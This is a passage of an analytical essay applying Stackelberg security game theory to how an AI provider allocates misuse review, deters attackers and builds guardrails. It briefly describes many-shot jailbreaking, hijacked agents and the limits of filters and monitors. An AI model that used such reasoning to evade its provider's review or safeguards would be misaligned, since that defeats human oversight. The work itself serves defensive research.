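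To connect this to Nash equilibrium, Korzhyk and colleagues replace the defender's payoffs with the negative of the attacker's payoffs, which makes the game zero-sum. Since coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, the defender's equilibrium plans are the same in both games, and only the attacker's probabilities differ. In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium plans are exactly those that minimize the most the attacker can gain.

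The condition on schedules comes from the step in which the provider moves to 0.74, because the defender must be able to lower coverage at one target without changing it anywhere else. Korzhyk and colleagues require that a resource able to cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set. This always holds when each resource covers one target at a time, like a dog team at an airport terminal or the provider's review team. It fails for US air marshals, who must fly out and back and so cannot cover only one of the two flights.

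One of their examples shows how much can go wrong without the condition. A single guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker cares only about the first pair, and the defender would much rather he attacked target 1.

| | Target 1, covered | Target 1, uncovered | Target 2, covered | Target 2, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 10 | 9 | −2 | −3 |
| Attacker | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

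If the attacker can watch the defender, she guards this pair only half the time, because guarding it more would make target 2 the better choice for him. He attacks target 1 and she gets 9.5. If he cannot watch, she has no reason to spend time guarding targets nobody wants to attack, so she guards this pair all the time. He attacks target 2 and she gets −2. A provider could face a similar problem if its reviewers had to read two kinds of traffic together.

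Such cases seem to be uncommon. Korzhyk and colleagues tested many settings, generating 1,000 random games with ten targets for each. When the attacker made one attack and each resource covered two or three targets, the Stackelberg plan generally failed to be a Nash plan in fewer than 6 per cent of games, and the failures disappeared as the number of available schedules grew. Failures were much more common when the attacker could hit two or three targets at once.

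The two-domain example meets the condition, so the provider's plan is 0.75 and 0.25 whether or not the fraudster can watch. His behaviour does change, however. If he always attacked fraud, the provider would do best to review fraud every day, and he would then do better to attack intrusion. In equilibrium he has to attack intrusion with a probability q that gives the provider no reason to favour either kind of review:

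10q = 4(1 − q), so q = 2/7.

The provider loses 7.5 on average from an intrusion attack and 1 from a fraud attack, so its expected loss is

(2/7) × 7.5 + (5/7) × 1 ≈ 2.86.

The theorem thus preserves the plan but not the predicted loss, which almost triples. The fraudster gains 1.5 in both cases.

The case for the plan is also weaker than it sounds. Against a fraudster who chooses intrusion with probability 2/7, the provider loses 2.86 under every plan, including reviewing fraud every day or never. The provider should always review intrusion if he chooses it slightly more often than that, and always review fraud if he chooses intrusion slightly less often.

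To arrive at 2/7, the fraudster would also need to know the provider's losses of 10 and 4. Korzhyk and colleagues consider the assumption that an attacker has this kind of knowledge harder to justify than the assumption that he watches the defence. A real fraudster who has not watched may act on a hunch, and the provider's loss can then be anything from 1, if he is certain to choose fraud, to 7.5, if he is certain to choose intrusion.

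The paper also sketches a game in which the attacker sees the odds with probability p and otherwise sees nothing. Whenever the Stackelberg plan is also a Nash plan, it remains an equilibrium plan for every value of p. In the example, the expected loss would be p × 1 + (1 − p) × 2.86, or 1.93 when p is 0.5.

These figures count against the claim that assuming an observant attacker is conservative. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that in any game the leader's Stackelberg payoff is at least as high as her payoff in any Nash equilibrium, because she could always commit to her part of that equilibrium and benefit from the tie rule. Assuming the attacker is watching therefore gives the more optimistic prediction.

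### An attacker who has the odds wrong

Suppose the fraudster has watched the provider and believes that it reviews fraud with probability 0.80. He then values fraud at 6 × 0.20 = 1.2 and intrusion at 2 × 0.80 = 1.6, so he attacks intrusion. The provider actually reviews intrusion with probability 0.25, and it loses 7.5. The mistake doesn't reduce the fraudster's expected payoff, since both domains are worth 1.5 to him at the true review probabilities, so he would have no reason to correct it.

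An error in the other direction does no extra harm. If the attacker believes the probability is 0.70, he attacks fraud and the provider loses 1, as predicted. The outcome depends on which side of 0.75 his estimate falls, and with a limited number of observations that is largely luck.

In *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia assume that an attacker sees a certain number of the defender's daily draws and treats the observed frequencies as the true ones. If the fraudster does the same and still breaks ties in favour of fraud, the losses are as follows.

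| Days watched | Chance that he attacks intrusion | Loss with fraud coverage 0.75 | Best fraud coverage against him | Loss with that coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 5.11 | about 0.45 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 41% | 3.70 | about 0.59 | 1.82 |
| Very many | close to 50% | close to 4.25 | just below 0.75 | close to 1 |
| Knows the exact odds | 0% | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

The loss at 0.75 does not fall steadily towards 1 as the fraudster watches for longer. After 20 days, he has a 20 per cent chance of having seen exactly 15 days of fraud review and 5 of intrusion review, in which case the tie rule sends him to fraud. Exact ties become rarer the longer he watches, and his estimate ends up above 0.75 about half the time. The loss of 1 therefore requires exact knowledge, and a fraudster with nearly exact knowledge causes an average loss more than four times as large.

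The provider can avoid most of this by reviewing less fraud and more intrusion, so that a sampling error is less likely to change the fraudster's choice. How far to shift depends on how long the fraudster watches. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) presents a method for computing the defender's plan when the number of observations is known. In simulations, the method significantly improved the defender's results. A provider would first have to estimate that number. If it planned for 5 days of watching and the fraudster knew the exact odds, it would lose 4 × 0.55 = 2.2 instead of 1.

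### An attacker who knows the day's assignment

Vorobeychik, An and Tambe point out in *Infinite Horizon Adversarial Patrolling on Networks* that many real attackers can see where the defender currently is. In the provider's case, an insider might reveal the assignment, or the team might follow a visible routine.

A fraudster who knows the assignment attacks whichever domain the team is not reading. If the team reviews fraud with probability c, the expected loss is

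10c + 4(1 − c) = 4 + 6c.

With c = 0.75 this is 8.5, and the fraudster's expected gain doubles from 1.5 to 3. The provider now does best with a fixed schedule of reviewing intrusion every day, which gives a loss of 4.

The provider may be unsure whether the assignment will leak. If the fraudster learns it with probability r and otherwise knows only the odds, a plan with c no higher than 0.75 has an expected loss of

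r(4 + 6c) + (1 − r) × 4(1 − c) = 4 + (10r − 4)c.

As long as r is below 0.4, the loss falls as c rises, and c = 0.75 remains the best plan. Above 0.4, the provider should always review intrusion. A leak must therefore be fairly likely before the provider should change its plan, but even a small chance of one makes the original prediction of the loss too low. At c = 0.75 the loss is 1 + 7.5r, so a 10 per cent chance of a leak raises it from 1 to 1.75.

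### When the assumption is conservative

Kim and colleagues' principle does hold when the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. Suppose the attacker wants only to hurt the provider, so he gains 10 from an unreviewed intrusion and 4 from an unreviewed fraud. The provider then reviews intrusion five days in seven and loses 2.86 on average, whichever he attempts. (This is also its maximin plan, the one whose worst outcome is least bad.) His mistaken beliefs about the odds can't raise that loss. In larger zero-sum games he may mistakenly choose an inferior option, but that only helps the defender. Blum and colleagues prove that in any zero-sum security game, the plan designed for a perfectly informed attacker does at least as well as predicted against an attacker with any number of observations.

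They also show that the defender loses little by using that plan instead of one tailored to the number of observations. With payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, m resources that each cover at most d targets, and k observations, the loss is at most of the order of √(ln(mdk)/k), regardless of the total number of targets. This is reassuring mainly when the attacker makes many observations. For one guard who covers one target, the explicit bound in their proof is 0.88 after 20 observations, on a scale only 2 units wide, and 0.17 after 1,000.

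The result fails when the attacker's and defender's interests are not opposed. Blum and colleagues construct a game in which the difference comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 even when the attacker has made many observations. The fraudster is a milder case of the same problem. Even after he has watched for very many days, he causes an average loss of about 4.25 under the standard plan, while a slightly different plan would have kept the loss close to 1.

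If a purely hostile attacker learns the day's assignment, the plan's expected loss rises from 2.86 to 10 × 2/7 + 4 × 5/7 ≈ 5.71. The principle therefore holds only if the attacker's interests are opposed to the defender's and he knows no more than the odds of each assignment.

Researchers disagree about how often the first condition holds. Blum and colleagues call it "quite mild" in practice and cite two deployed systems with zero-sum payoffs, PROTECT for the US Coast Guard and TRUSTS for fare inspections on public transport. Korzhyk and colleagues write that security games in deployed applications are not zero-sum. They may have had different systems in mind, chiefly those for Los Angeles International Airport and the air marshals. Real attackers' interests may not be opposed to the defender's even when a modeller uses zero-sum payoffs. Zero-sum payoffs do describe fare evasion well because,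 as Xu explains, the passenger saves exactly the ticket price that the operator loses.

The game about malicious annotators, for which Kim and colleagues state their principle, may also be close to zero-sum, because the developer wants to prevent exactly the harm the attacker seeks. Their reviewer game is not close to zero-sum if the attackers are criminals seeking profit, because the money someone makes from a scam is a poor measure of the harm it does to the provider or the public. Kim and colleagues list partly observable audits as an open problem and suggest studying what can be guaranteed against weaker attackers.

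### Experiments with people as attackers

The calculations so far assume that an attacker forms a belief about the odds and makes the best choice given that belief. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested how people choose with different amounts of information. Engineering students at the University of Southern California had to steal treasure from behind one of eight doors, three of which were guarded by pirates. The doors stood for the eight terminals at Los Angeles International Airport. The players saw both sides' payoffs for every door. Before choosing, they either saw the pirates' positions in 0, 5 or 20 earlier rounds or were told the exact probability of a guard at each door. They started with 8 dollars and won or lost 15 cents per point.

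The main comparison involved 178 students, with 40 choices for each combination of payoffs, information and guarding plan. In the first of four sets of payoffs, the defender's predicted reward under the standard Stackelberg plan was 0.39. That prediction depended on the players choosing one particular door, and few did.

| Information | Players who chose the predicted door |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
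| 5 observations | 7.5% |
| 20 observations | 17.5% |
| Exact probabilities | 12.5% |

When players knew the exact probabilities, the standard plan gave the defender an average of −2.19. A modified plan that allowed for mistaken beliefs and imperfect choices averaged −0.33 under the same conditions. Players who knew the odds were no more likely to choose the predicted door than those who didn't, so lack of information cannot fully explain the standard plan's poor result. The players also made errors in choosing.

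The experiment gives clearer evidence about people who have seen nothing. Pita and colleagues expected them to assume that the guards were spread evenly over the doors, a habit that psychologists call anchoring. In their model, a person's belief about a probability is

believed probability = α × (even spread) + (1 − α) × (true probability),

where α is 1 for someone with no information and falls as the person learns more. When players had no observations, the plan that assumed α = 1 did best in all four sets of payoffs. In the second set, it gave the defender an average of 0.70, compared with −1.46 for a plan that allowed for imperfect choices but not for anchoring.

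These results probably exaggerate how much defenders usually lose by using the standard plan, because Pita and colleagues chose three of the four sets of payoffs so that small departures from the attacker's best choice would hurt the defender. In the fourth set, which was zero-sum, the standard plan did best of those tested when players knew the exact probabilities. Even in that game, a plan that accounted for anchoring did significantly better after five observations. This agrees with the theory that the standard plan is safe in a zero-sum game but can fail to take advantage of the attacker's mistakes.

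Exploiting anchoring is risky, as the two-domain example shows. Suppose the provider thinks the fraudster has an α of 0.25. It can raise its review of fraud to 0.83, because he will believe the figure is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.83 ≈ 0.75 and still attack fraud. The loss falls from 1 to 0.67. But if he knows the odds, he attacks intrusion and the loss is 8.3. In an experiment by Pita and colleagues, plans based on a high α also did badly once players knew the probabilities.

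### An attacker who pays to watch

An attacker partly decides how much he learns about the defence. Surveillance delays the attack and may expose him. *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (An, Brown and colleagues, 2013) models an attacker who starts with a belief about the defender's plan and whose payoff falls by a fixed amount with each observation. After every observation, he updates his belief and decides whether to attack or watch again.

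Each new observation changes the attacker's belief less than the one before, while the cost stays the same, so he never observes beyond a certain point. An and colleagues show that the maximum number of observations is roughly M/λ minus a constant, where λ is the cost of an observation and M is the largest difference between the attacker's payoffs for success and failure at any target. This limit lets them work backwards from the last possible observation to find the attacker's best decision after every possible history. The defender then chooses the plan with the best average result over all the histories that end in an attack.

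An and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated games with five targets and one guard, averaging results over 20 games at a time. Payoffs to each side ranged from 0 to 10 for a success and from −10 to 0 for a failure, and the cost of each observation ranged from 0.2 to 0.6. At a cost of 0.4, the limit averaged 30 observations. The new method gave the defender the best results at every cost, followed by a plan designed for a fixed number of observations and then the standard Stackelberg plan. The new method still did best when the defender overestimated the cost by as much as 0.2. The researchers did not test underestimates, which would have taken much longer to compute.

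The simulated attacker behaved exactly as the winning method assumed, and the defender knew the attacker's initial belief. The results therefore show how much a defender can gain from a correct model of surveillance, but not whether a real defender could obtain such a model.

The initial belief matters a great deal in the two-domain example. Suppose the fraudster considers every division of the team's time equally likely. On average he expects even coverage, so he expects to gain 3 from fraud. If he could learn the true odds for free, he would switch to intrusion whenever fraud coverage was above 0.75, and his expected gain would rise to 3.25. Perfect information is therefore worth only 0.25 to him. If a day of watching reduces his payoff by more than that, he attempts fraud immediately and the provider loses 1.

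But a fraudster who is initially convinced that the coverage of fraud is 0.80, and who decides that watching the defence is not worth the effort, immediately attempts intrusion instead, and the provider loses 7.5. Making surveillance harder therefore does not necessarily protect the provider, because the attacker then acts on his initial belief, which may be bad for the provider.

### What a user of an AI system can see

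An AI provider's defences are partly visible to users. A user sees a refusal at once, as in Han and Zhu's model of a jailbreak attempt. A published usage policy describes what the provider forbids, but not how it divides its reviewers' time. Users can learn something about that from account bans, which come later than refusals and only when a review has found something. Users don't see reviews that lead to no action.

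Conitzer analyses this kind of mixture in his work on partial commitment. He groups the defender's actions that look the same from outside. The defender can build a reputation for how often it picks from each group, but not for which action it picks within a group, because there it will always choose whatever suits it best at the time. In one of his examples, the defender has four actions and gets a payoff of 2 if the attacker can observe nothing, 3.5 if the attacker can only tell which of two pairs the action belongs to, and 6.5 if the attacker can distinguish all four.

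If users could not observe anything about the provider's choice between fraud and intrusion review, the provider could do no better than its Nash equilibrium loss of 2.86. Announcing the probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 would not help, because the provider can achieve a loss of 1 only if the fraudster can observe enough to believe them.

An attacker would most naturally judge the defence by its bans, but the number of bans depends on the amount of misuse as well as the amount of review. Suppose there are four fraud attempts for every three intrusion attempts, and the team spends 75 per cent of its time on fraud and 25 per cent on intrusion, catching every attempt in the domain it is reading. Bans for fraud and intrusion then occur in the ratio 0.75 × 4 to 0.25 × 3, or four to one. A fraudster who counts bans correctly but ignores the difference in volume concludes that the team spends 80 per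 cent of its time on fraud. He therefore attempts intrusion, and although the provider has followed its plan exactly, it loses 7.5.

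## What attackers want, what attacks cost and which attacks are possible

A fraudster who knows the review odds exactly can still surprise the provider, because the provider's plan also depends on what each attack is worth to him. The provider assumed that fraud was worth 6 to him and intrusion 2, but suppose intrusion is really worth 2.1. If the provider reviews fraud with probability 0.75, he expects 2.1 × 0.75 = 1.575 from intrusion and only 1.5 from fraud, so he attempts intrusion and the provider loses 7.5 instead of 1. If the provider had known the right value, it would have reviewed fraud with probability 0.74 and lost 1.04.

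### Where the payoffs come from

Most modellers get the attacker's payoffs from experts. Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe (2011), in *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, describe how expert analysis and historical data supply estimates of terrorists' preferences and capabilities. The experts' task is difficult because, according to Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014) in *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty*, they have to judge what an attack on each target would do to lives, property and economic activity. These are harms to the public, which the attacker may value quite differently.

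Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013) point out in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* that experts may know which targets an attacker prefers without knowing by how much. The provider's experts could be right that the fraudster prefers fraud to intrusion, but a coverage of 0.75 is optimal only if fraud is worth exactly three times as much to him as intrusion.

When attacks are frequent, attackers' choices are evidence of what they want. *Making the Most of Our Regrets* (Nguyen, Fave and colleagues, 2015) describes research on protecting wildlife, forests and fisheries that relies on plentiful records of past attacks to estimate payoffs and learn how attackers behave. An AI provider also faces repeated attacks, but each choice reveals only a little. If an attacker who knows the odds chooses fraud when its coverage is c, the provider learns that fraud is worth at least c/(1 − c)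 times as much to him as intrusion. At a coverage of 0.70, that is 2.33 times, and the provider could record fraud attempts at that coverage for a year without learning whether the true ratio is 2.4 or 10.

To learn more, the provider would have to raise the coverage of fraud until the fraudster switched to intrusion. Sinha and colleagues describe methods like this, in which the defender tries a series of carefully chosen plans on a rational attacker with unknown payoffs. These methods are guaranteed to find the best plan after a manageable number of trials. But in the example, the provider loses more than 7.5 on average in the trial that makes the fraudster switch. A provider might accept that loss for minor abuse, but probably not for attacks that could cause a disaster.

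### Leaving a margin

Overestimating the value of intrusion does much less damage than underestimating it. If intrusion is really worth 1.9, the fraudster still attempts fraud, and the provider loses 1 when it could have lost 0.96. The provider should therefore plan as if intrusion were worth somewhat more than its best estimate. To be safe for any value up to v, it can review fraud with probability at most 6/(6 + v).

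| Highest value of intrusion the plan tolerates | Error tolerated | Coverage of fraud | Provider's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2.1 | 5% | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| 2.57 | 29% | 0.70 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 200% | 0.50 | 2 |

Reviewing fraud with probability 0.70 tolerates an underestimate of up to 29 per cent and costs only 0.2 more than the equilibrium plan. Since an underestimate would otherwise cost the provider an extra 6.5, the 0.2 is worth paying if the chance of an underestimate within that range is more than about 3 per cent.

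Margins matter more in larger games because the equilibrium usually makes the attacker indifferent among many targets. If ten targets are tied, and the errors in their estimated values are independent and similar in size, the attacker has a one in ten chance of preferring the target that the tie rule selected.

Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich build the margin into the game by having experts give a lowest and a highest value for each of the attacker's payoffs. Each defense plan then gives every target a lowest and a highest expected value for the attacker. He can always get at least the largest of the lowest values, so any target whose highest value reaches that level might be his best choice. The defender chooses the plan whose worst result across those targets is least bad.

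Suppose the provider's experts estimate that fraud is worth between 5 and 7 to the fraudster and intrusion between 1.5 and 2.5. If the provider reviews fraud with probability c, the fraudster can expect at least 5(1 − c) from fraud and at most 2.5c from intrusion. Intrusion cannot be his best choice if c is below two thirds. The provider therefore reviews fraud slightly less than two thirds of the time and can count on a loss of about 1.33.

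In tests on 200 random games, this kind of plan did only slightly worse than the standard one when the original payoffs were correct. In other tests, which drew payoffs from probability distributions, plans that treated the average payoffs as exact did poorly throughout. Plans with a margin also rely less on the tie rule, which is another reason given in the paper to prefer them. But the guarantee fails if the true payoff lies outside its interval, and if experts give very wide intervals to be safe, the plan gives up a lot of performance.

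Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues reduce that loss by asking the experts more questions. They judge a plan by its maximum regret, the most it could fall short of the best plan for the true payoffs. In each question, they ask whether a payoff is above the midpoint of its interval, choosing the target where they expect the answer to reduce this regret most.

For example, if the provider knows that fraud is worth 6 to the fraudster but knows only that intrusion is worth between 1 and 4, it has to limit its coverage of fraud to 0.60. If intrusion is worth 1, the provider loses 1.03 more than it needed to. If an expert then says that intrusion is worth less than 2.5, the provider can raise coverage of fraud to 0.71, and its largest possible regret falls to 0.61. If the expert says intrusion is worth more than 2.5, the plan stays the same, but the largest possible regret falls to 0.42.

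In random games with 20 targets, a fast version of the method reduced regret significantly faster than asking about randomly chosen targets. But the method assumes every answer is correct, so one mistaken answer can permanently exclude the true value.

### What it takes to deter an attacker

The fraudster has no expenses, so he always attacks one domain or the other. Real attacks take time and money, and a defender may be able to make them unprofitable. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when this is possible. In their game, the defender first decides how much to invest in finding flaws and how much in repairing them after a successful attack. The attacker sees these investments, then decides how much effort to put into finding a flaw before the defender does.

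The defender finds and removes flaws at rate m. If the attacker gets there first, the defender repairs the damage at rate μ, so a compromise lasts 1/μ on average. The attacker chooses an amount of effort a, and each unit of effort costs c_A and adds r to the rate at which he finds flaws. (The subscript distinguishes this cost from coverage, c.) He gains v for every unit of time that his exploit works. If the time each side needs is random and exponentially distributed, he wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m), and his expected payoff is

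(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − c_A × a.

A little more effort raises his expected gain at the rate (v/μ) × rm/(ra + m)² and his expenses at the rate c_A. Extra effort brings in less and less as a grows, so if it does not pay at a = 0, it never does. At a = 0, the gain per unit of effort is vr/(mμ). The attacker therefore makes no effort at all if vr/(mμ) is no more than c_A, which is the same as

m × μ ≥ θ, where θ = vr/c_A.

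The product of the discovery rate and the repair rate has to reach θ, so a defender that is slow at one can compensate by being fast at the other. If the product is below θ, the attacker increases his effort until the last unit only just pays for itself. At that point (ra + m)² = θm/μ, so the probability of a compromise is

1 − m/(ra + m) = 1 − √(mμ/θ).

In Majumdar and Chavan's basic example, gain is 4 and productivity and cost are both 1, so θ is 4. They describe these values as illustrative, not calibrated to data on real attacks. A defender with mμ = 4 deters the attacker completely if its estimate of θ is right.

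| What the defender got wrong | True θ | Probability of compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 |
| The gain is 10% larger | 4.4 | 0.05 |
| The cost is a quarter as large | 16 | 0.50 |
| Gain and productivity are twice as large, and the cost is half as large | 32 | 0.65 |
| The gain is ten times larger | 40 | 0.68 |

A small error does less harm here than in the two-domain example, because the attacker gradually increases his effort instead of switching to a far more damaging target. But θ combines three hard-to-estimate quantities, and their errors multiply. The cheapest way to deter the attacker sets mμ equal to θ, because any excess costs money, and this leaves no margin for error. Doubling both rates would still deter the attacker if θ were four times the estimate.

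An error in θ can make the prediction much worse than the plan. In one of the paper's settings, the discovery and repair rates both start at 1, each extra unit costs 0.6 for discovery and 1.2 for repair, and the defender loses 8 per unit of compromise time. If attack effort costs 1 per unit, the defender's best plan is to deter the attacker by raising the discovery rate m to 2.83 and the repair rate μ to 1.41, at a cost of 1.59. If attack effort actually costs 0.25 per unit, the same plan leaves a 50 per cent chance of compromise, and the defender's total cost, including expected losses, is 4.42.

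A defender that knew the true cost of attack would choose m = 1.21 and μ = 2.30 rather than try to deter the attacker. It would accept a 58 per cent chance of compromise in exchange for shorter compromises, at a total cost of 3.71. The mistaken plan costs 19 per cent more than this best plan and nearly three times what the defender expected.

Spending on repair makes sense only when harm builds up for as long as an exploit works, as it may when an attacker uses a hijacked AI agent to read a company's email. If the attacker needs only a single dangerous answer, fixing the flaw afterwards cannot take that answer back.

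The paper's simulations agree closely with its formulas, but they draw their waiting times from the same model. The agreement therefore confirms the calculations and provides no evidence about how real attackers behave.

### When attacks become cheaper

A defender's correct estimate of θ may be wrong within a year, because attackers increasingly use AI models and the cost of a given level of performance is falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI research, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

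The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 75-fold a year, but the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. An attack that only the most expensive models can carry out may therefore soon become affordable. The rate also varies by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of a 24.5-fold fall per year on one mathematics benchmark and a 3.23-fold fall on another.

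If the attacker's cost per unit of effort fell 13-fold, θ would rise from 4 to 52, and a defender that kept mμ at 4 would face a 72 per cent chance of compromise. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for most attacks, because benchmark costs leave out much of what an attacker pays for, such as new accounts and ways to launder money. If model use made up half of the attacker's costs and the rest stayed the same, a 13-fold fall in the price of models would reduce the total by only 46 per cent, and the chance of compromise would be 27 per cent. The total could fall further if a model also replaced people the attacker used to pay. No one has measured how fast the cost of attacks is falling, but that cost is unlikely to stay constant while one of its main components changes so quickly.

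Cheaper models help defenders too. In Majumdar and Chavan's game with a fixed repair rate, deterrence is worth paying for if an extra unit of discovery costs no more than L × c_A/(2vr), where L is the defender's loss per unit of compromise time. If discovery and attack effort become cheaper by the same factor, deterrence that was worth paying for remains so. This resembles Landolt and colleagues' finding that the gap between the two sides' models matters more than the level they share. But the defender has to spend the savings on more discovery. If it keeps discovering at last year's rate, only the attacker benefits from the lower prices.

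### Attacks missing from the list

The provider's plan covers fraud and intrusion. Suppose the fraudster can also use the model for extortion, which the provider has not considered and never reviews. He would gain 2 from extortion but expects only 1.5 from either fraud or intrusion under the equilibrium plan, so he chooses extortion and the provider loses 10.

With an even split between fraud and intrusion, fraud would have been worth 3 to the attacker, so he would have stayed with it and the provider would have lost only 2. The equilibrium plan makes an omission more dangerous because it reduces the attacker's gain from the listed targets as far as possible, so he can do better with an unlisted attack even if it gains him little.

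A provider can test for missing attacks. Majumdar and Chavan examine when this eventually succeeds, using a much finer list in which each attack is a particular prompt or conversation. They assume there are N possible attacks, that each round of testing has at least a probability ε of finding any given unresolved attack, and that the defender repairs every attack it finds before the next round. They also assume that later updates never undo a repair.

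Under these assumptions, an attack remains unresolved after t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one of the N attacks remains is no more than the sum of their individual chances, which is at most

N × (1 − ε)^t.

This approaches 0 as t increases, so the defender eventually resolves every attack with probability 1. If ε is 1 per cent, 991 rounds are enough to resolve 1,000 attacks with 95 per cent confidence, and 1,682 rounds, less than 70 per cent more, are enough for a million. If ε is 0.1 per cent, however, 1,000 attacks would need 9,904 rounds.

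But ε has to hold for every attack, including the most obscure. If each round tries one of 1,000 attacks at random, ε is 0.1 per cent, and the defender needs an average of about 7,500 rounds to resolve them all one by one. Repairs that stop whole families of attacks greatly reduce that number. If the 1,000 attacks form ten families of 100, and finding any member lets the defender stop its whole family, the average falls to 29 rounds.

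The assumption about updates is also hard to meet. Majumdar and Chavan cite research showing that further training can disrupt a model's safety behaviour. They recommend testing every update against all previously accepted attacks, along with some harmless requests so that a filter cannot pass by blocking everything.

The guarantee weakens when the list of possible attacks keeps growing. Longer conversations and new tools make new attacks possible, such as many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of the model misbehaving. If the defender always has some chance of finding each attack once it becomes possible, the defender will eventually stop it. But the defender may never have stopped every attack at once, and the attacker needs only one that works. For example, if ten new attacks become possible every round and the defender has a 10 per cent chance per round of finding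 each unresolved attack, each lasts ten rounds on average, and about 100 are open at any time.

### Whether fixed guardrails can be complete

Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no fixed set of guardrails (the filters and rules that decide which prompts a system accepts) can stop every prompt that violates a policy. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

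Vassilev first shows that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always make one longer by adding harmless text. For any number n, only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n" is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts x.

Suppose the guardrail could verify a proof of the statement for some x. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it finds a prompt x with such a proof, then outputs x. The program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, and the rest of it has a fixed length. For large n, the program is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program that short can output. Because of this contradiction, the guardrail cannot verify the statement for any x,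 even though it is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof does not establish this. The guardrail cannot verify a particular statement about the length of programs that output a prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. For example, a filter that rejects everything blocks every forbidden prompt, although it makes the system useless. The proof also uses a program that searches the forbidden prompts one by one, which assumes that a procedure for identifying them already exists.

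Vassilev also offers a version for real systems, which accept only prompts of limited length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of forbidden ones exists in principle, but nobody could test that many prompts in practice.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers guards that block all forbidden outputs without blocking legitimate ones. If a model can output any string, such a guard exists if and only if the set of forbidden outputs is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine whether an output belongs to it. A policy that bans a precisely specified set of phrases meets this condition.

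*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) analyses a harder task, where a guardrail must decide whether an AI agent may run a given program. For any non-trivial set of dangerous programs of the kind the paper studies, no algorithm can block every program in the set without also blocking some outside it. A finite blacklist cannot cover the set because the set is infinite. Watching a program as it runs is easier than judging it in advance. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* shows that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on named harmful actions if it sees every action and can stop each one.

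These results still allow imperfect defences to be useful. Vassilev recommends searching continually for new adversarial prompts and updating the guardrails to block them. Majumdar and Chavan model essentially this process, and they see no conflict with Vassilev's result, because each version of a defence can miss some attack that later versions stop.

A provider can also set aside some review for attacks it has not thought of. In the example, it could add a third category for all other traffic and assume that the best attack there is worth 2 to the fraudster. To make all three categories equally attractive to him, it must set coverage to about 0.71 for fraud and 0.14 each for intrusion and the new category. Extortion is then worth no more to him than fraud, and the predicted loss rises from 1 to 1.14. This optimistically assumes that reviewers recognize an unfamiliar kind of attack as reliably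 as a familiar one.

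## How well the attacker chooses

The provider's predicted loss of 1 depends on the fraudster choosing whichever option is better for the provider when he is indifferent between fraud and intrusion. The standard defence of this assumption is that a slight change in coverage would give the attacker a strict preference for that option. This works only if the defender can make such a change and the attacker is precise enough to respond to it.

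### When no small change is enough

The provider can move a little review from fraud to intrusion because its team reads one domain at a time. Defenders have less freedom when their guards cover several targets together. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) shows that the standard defence can then fail completely. In one of its examples, a single guard covers either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone.

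| Target | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, uncovered | Defender, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | −8 | −3 | 30 |

If the guard covers the group of three with probability x, the attacker expects 1 − 2x from target 1, twice that from target 2, three times that from target 3, and 12x − 8 from target 4. At x = 0.5, the first three are all worth 0 to him and target 4 is worth −2. Under the tie rule, he attacks target 2, where the defender expects 0.5 × 100 = 50.

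No nearby plan comes close to that result. If x is slightly below 0.5, the three values are positive and target 3 has the highest. If x is slightly above 0.5, they are negative and target 1 has the highest. The defender expects roughly 0 in both cases. Target 2 is never the attacker's only best choice, whatever the defender does. The defender should instead raise x to just above 9/14, where the attacker prefers target 4 and the defender expects about 8.8.

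Guo and colleagues call a target inducible if some defender plan makes it the attacker's only best choice. They propose a different equilibrium, in which the defender relies only on outcomes it can bring about by slightly adjusting its plan. This equilibrium always exists, and in their tests it took about as long to compute as the standard one. The two equilibria coincide if the attacked target has some coverage and the schedules meet Korzhyk and colleagues' condition that a resource able to cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it.

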